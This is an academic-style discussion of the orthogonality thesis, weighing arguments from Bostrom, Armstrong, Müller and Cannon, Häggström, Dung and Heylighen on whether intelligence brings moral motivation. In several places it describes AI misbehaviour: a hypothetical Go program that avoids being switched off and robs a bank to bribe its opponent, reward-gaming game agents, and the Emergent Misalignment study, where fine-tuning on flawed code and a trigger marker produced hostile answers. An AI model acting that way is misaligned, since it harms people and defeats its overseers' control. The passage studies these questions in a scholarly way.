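The orthogonality thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

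Bostrom says his orthogonality thesis could survive even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. A machine might be flawless at finding means to its goals but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. He illustrates the difference between intelligence and full rationality with a man Derek Parfit imagined, who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, but the man could still be as skilled as anyone at planning, for example at scheduling his painful operations for Tuesdays.

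Bostrom leaves moral understanding out of his definition of intelligence, but this doesn't make his thesis true by definition, because prediction itself might depend on moral understanding. A critic could argue that a machine whose plans affect people must predict how they will react, and must therefore learn about their morality. If moral truths motivate whoever learns them, the machine would become moral by studying people. But to predict them it needs to learn only what they *believe* is wrong, like the anthropologist among the Kumi, and internalists don't expect that knowledge to motivate anyone.

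In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose goal was to become less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could hardly function. Setting such cases aside, he says that anyone who denies the thesis must think there is some goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one that did. That sounds implausible, but as Armstrong notes, it follows from the denial, so someone who already believes that great intelligence brings moral insight may accept it.

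Armstrong's stronger argument uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer specifies, and it predicts and plans in the same way whatever the reward is for. No real computer could run it, but the conceptual reading concerns what is conceivable, and AIXI is a fairly exact description of a superb reasoner with an arbitrary goal.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring what machines will probably be like from what is possible in theory. Similarly, we can't infer how common amoral reasoners are from the fact that they are possible.

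### Could a machine think about everything except its own goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that such a machine would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that an argument combining the two claims is invalid.

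Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They imagine a much better program for the board game Go, which works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why a program that can reason about power switches and bribes could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

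In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers by distinguishing being able to consider a thought from accepting it. He argues that a superintelligent program could consider any thought that we can, but would accept only what it had found to be true, because intelligence also helps a reasoner reject falsehoods.

| Thought | Could the program consider it? | Would the program accept it? |
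|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Yes | Yes |
| The moon consists of green cheese | Yes | No, because it is false |
| Killing everyone would be bad, even if I won just as many games | Yes | No, if "bad" means "bad for winning"; perhaps, if it means "morally wrong" |

Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep its present goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises a mountain of paperclips if the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The first machine would agree because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

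Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes give up their deepest goals after reflection. Dung replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people also seem to pursue religion or friendship for its own sake, and some of them later decide that doing so was a mistake. Dung's better reply is that a machine's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if ours do not.

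Müller and Cannon accept that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. This concedes most of what a critic of the dependence claim needs, because the claim is about instrumental intelligence. They suspect that a very high level of it would require understanding how other agents reflect on their goals. But a machine could understand this about people without reflecting on its own goals, much as a trickster can understand a widow's shame without feeling any.

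### From moral knowledge to moral conduct

Some people expect intelligent machines to be moral because they think intelligent people tend to be. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong draws the opposite lesson from a list of scientists ranging from Charles Darwin, a humanitarian, to Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Neither set of examples is strong evidence. Many of the scientists who left Germany were targets of Nazi persecution, so they had reasons besides morality to oppose the Nazis.

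The first of Dung's two arguments for the orthogonality thesis is that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. A machine might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent papers on ethics, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to follow its own advice.

Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation is a good answer to people who infer good conduct from good moral reasoning. It works less well against Peter Railton, whom Dung also criticizes. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If responding to moral considerations includes having some motivation to act on them, his suggestion is a version of the dependence claim, and the distinction doesn't refute it. But Railton would need evidence, and the research on psychopaths, which he cites,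 supports him only weakly.

Dung's second argument is about a chain of claims that a moral realist can make: a superintelligent being would discover moral facts along with all the others, and internalism guarantees that it would then have some motivation to act on them. Some realists add that such a being would see that a pain is just as bad when it comes on a Tuesday or when someone else feels it.

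Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for a version of this combination of views in which moral knowledge compels the reasoner to act. He doubts that it is true, but admits that if it were, his argument for stable goals would fail. That argument assumes that a machine can have paperclips as its final goal however much it learns, and a realist of this kind denies that.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would say only that it had not sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which Dung writes is "not comforting".

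The reply is sound, for the same reason that internalism does not help the heir's victims. A machine without moral knowledge could still predict and plan better than any of us, even if we count moral insight as part of superintelligence and so agree with the realist that the machine is not superintelligent.

### Does intelligence need values to work?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues against the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that no reasoner can consider every possibility, so a reasoner needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves to consider, which Heylighen says is more than the number of particles in the universe. Evolution has given animals such values, so an animal spits out a bitter berry without working out what the berry would do to it. He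 concludes that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden".

A reasoner may well have to care about something to know where to look, and Hume thought much the same. But the values that direct attention need not be moral. An heir may notice which cup his uncle prefers because he wants the inheritance, just as a hawk notices a movement in the grass because it is hungry.

Heylighen also thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, absorb human values together with human knowledge, because they learn from text by people who mostly condemn murder and theft. Citing other researchers, he adds that the models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning, which is some evidence that the two skills go together. But he holds that the models have no goals of their own, so on his account their good answers are not a sign of moral motivation.

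### Evidence from trained AI systems

Dung draws tentative support for the orthogonality thesis from reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and training strengthens whatever behavior earns it. Engineers can use this method with almost any reward. Some programs have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. Dung leaves open whether a program could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems from just any reward.

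More recent work on language models suggests that conduct can change greatly without a matching change in knowledge. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers also trained a version to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain marker, and its answers to other questions turned hostile only when the marker was present. The same network, with the same stored knowledge, could therefore behave well or badly. This casts doubt on Heylighen's confidence that learned values will keep such systems from making monstrous suggestions. But it doesn't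 show that the original model had moral motivation that the extra training removed. The model may have produced both kinds of answer without caring about anything, just as a novelist can write lines for a murderer without wanting anyone dead. The experiment also doesn't show that skill and conduct are fully independent, since training on a narrow kind of bad code affected answers about other things.
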